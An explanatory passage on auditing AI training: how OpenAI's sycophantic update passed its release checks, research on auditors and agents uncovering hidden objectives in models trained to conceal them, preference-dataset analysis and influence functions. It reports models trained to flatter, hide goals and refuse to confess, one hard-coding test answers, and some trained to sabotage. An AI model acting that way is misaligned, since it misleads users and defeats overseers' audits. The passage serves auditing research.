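The update's results on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users.

The trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' reactions. The trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If people tend to approve of flattery, it raises both the model's reward in training and its score in the trial. The experts' impressions were less precise, but they didn't depend on what users liked.

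#### How far OpenAI established the cause

OpenAI had a good record of the guidance in that it knew which changes it had made, but it was much less certain about their effects. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery disappears, which would settle the matter. User ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI didn't isolate how much.

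OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good.

### Searching for a hidden objective

OpenAI's investigators started with a fault that users had already noticed, but auditors of a new model have to find the fault first. They can study the guidance by reading the training data or the log, or study its effect by testing the trained model. Neither method can replace the other. Reading Clarke and colleagues' number lists would have revealed no German, and testing the model without the name "Michael" would have revealed none either.

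In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested what auditors can find when they don't know what to look for. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. Because only one team lacked access, we can't tell whether access or skill made the difference.

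Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could question the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. In one example, the agent found signs in the internal activity that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning it. A single run found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on an early idea, and combining findings from many runs raised the rate to 42%. Both the data search and the tools for examining internal activity were key to success, so the best results again came from studying the guidance together with its effect on the model. The researchers had used this challenge while developing the agent, so the results may look better than they would on a new challenge.

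#### Demonstrations leave less to find

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how much the form of training matters to an auditor who has only the finished model. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had behaved this way.

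The researchers also taught every model not to confess. Some models learned by copying answers that revealed nothing, and others learned from answers labelled good or bad, with confessions labelled bad. There were 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of teaching concealment, which made 56 models in total.

An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Averaged over the sets of tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and copied their concealment, but in only 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from demonstrations and labels.

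The most successful tool had a second model write the openings of many texts for the audited model to continue. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents, probably because the continuations resembled those documents. On the hardest models, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with ordinary conversation, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

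The channel that is hardest to infer from the finished model can be the easiest to inspect in the training log. An auditor with the training data might well rank the channels in a different order, since reading a few dozen demonstrations of flattery would quickly reveal it.

The agents also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the tests' expected answers into its code. A tool that examined the model's internal activity pointed to the format of competition problems, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

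Behaviour that a model doesn't conceal is easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent examine five models, three of which had learned to sabotage Anthropic but hadn't been trained to hide it. The auditors identified all three and flagged neither of the two harmless models.

### Reading what a preference dataset rewards

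A dataset of preferences can contain many thousands of judgements, and each entry records only which answer won. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that looks for the reasons. It has four steps:

1. A program converts both answers in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their content, and subtracts one list from the other.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such a list into a few recurring components, describes the differences with 32 features. About four are active in a typical pair.
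3. A language model reads example pairs and names each feature, for example "uses emojis". Another model checks the names on new pairs.
4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for its length.

The first three steps show which preferences the dataset could measure, without using the judgements. For example, if both answers in every pair are polite, the judgements can't show whether people value politeness.

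Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets and found opposite preferences in some of them. In data from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winning answer to a harmful request was often the unsafe one. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. A developer who trains a model on both datasets gives it contradictory guidance.

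#### How accurate the descriptions are

The usual measure of accuracy here is the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The readable features predicted judgements with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model. The features therefore account for about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and an auditor who reads the list of features misses the rest.

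In one dataset, some judges had written down their reasons, which matched at least one active feature in 60.4% of cases. Features not active in the pair also matched 33.3% of the time, so some of the agreement arises because the reasons and features are both rather general.

A feature can also predict judgements without being the reason for them. In another dataset, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the judges described themselves as politically centre or left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those questions. A reward model could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability everywhere, including in answers about pollution.

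To test the effect for refusals, Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 LMArena judgements in which the feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its other scores stayed about the same. This is good evidence that those judgements had caused much of the problem in the reward model. They didn't train a chatbot with the new model.

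This kind of analysis is needed even when the judge has written instructions. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Gemma, an open model from Google, compared answers using Claude's constitution as guidance. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet a reward model trained on Gemma's choices gave it a positive weight. The researchers could see this because they had built the reward model from a list of readable criteria, and they could prevent it by prohibiting positive weights for undesirable behaviour.

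### Tracing an error to single judgements

An auditor who finds a fault in a reward model may want to know which judgements caused it. The direct method is to retrain the model without each judgement in turn, which would take 15,000 training runs for a dataset of 15,000 comparisons. Influence functions use a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing each judgement.

The auditor first collects a set of trusted judgements. The loss measures how badly the reward model predicts a judgement, and the influence of training item i on the loss for the trusted set is

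−(slope of the trusted loss) × (curvature)⁻¹ × (slope of the loss on item i).

The slopes describe how each loss changes when the model's parameters change slightly, and the curvature describes how strongly the training data as a whole constrain those parameters.

Suppose five people rate a trip by the stairs 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and the simplest reward model predicts their average, 2. A trusted inspector rates the trip 1. If the loss is half the squared error, the trusted loss is 0.5 and its slope is 2 − 1 = 1. The slope for the rating of 6 is 2 − 6 = −4, and the curvature is 1. The influence of that rating is therefore 4, while each rating of 1 has an influence of −1. A positive influence means that giving the rating more weight would move the model's prediction further from the inspector's rating.

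Deleting one of five ratings changes its weight by −1/5, so the method predicts that deleting the 6 will lower the trusted loss by 0.8. Deleting it actually lowers the average to 1 and the loss by 0.5, to zero. The method identifies the right rating but overstates its effect, because it extrapolates from the effect of a very small change in weight.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, made influence functions fast enough to compute for a reward model with 8 billion parameters. They tested the method by altering some of 15,000 human comparisons to favour longer answers in one test and sycophantic answers in another. Influence separated the altered comparisons from the others with an AUC of 0.8 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. An AUC of 0.711 means that a randomly chosen altered comparison has higher influence than a randomly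 chosen unaltered one 71% of the time. Methods that looked for unusual or uncertain items reached an AUC of about 0.6.

The method was then applied to the original data, with no errors added. Human reviewers found that 47 of the 100 comparisons with the most harmful influence had the wrong label, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. Of the other 53 flagged comparisons, 38 were labeled correctly and 15 were ties, so the method is better for choosing which comparisons to review than for deciding which to delete.

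The trusted set determines what the method can find. To detect a preference for length, Min and colleagues used comparisons in which the better answer was short. As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough, but when they came from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.62. An auditor using this method therefore has to suspect a fault before tracing it, whereas Movva and colleagues' method can suggest faults nobody had thought of.

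These estimates end at the reward model. The language model trained on its scores may exploit some of the errors and never encounter others.

Tracing is harder still for a robot that learns while it acts, because the calculation assumes that removing one item leaves the rest of the data unchanged. If the operator hadn't stopped the parcel robot at the stairs on the first morning, it would have gone down them, and everything it recorded afterwards might have been different.
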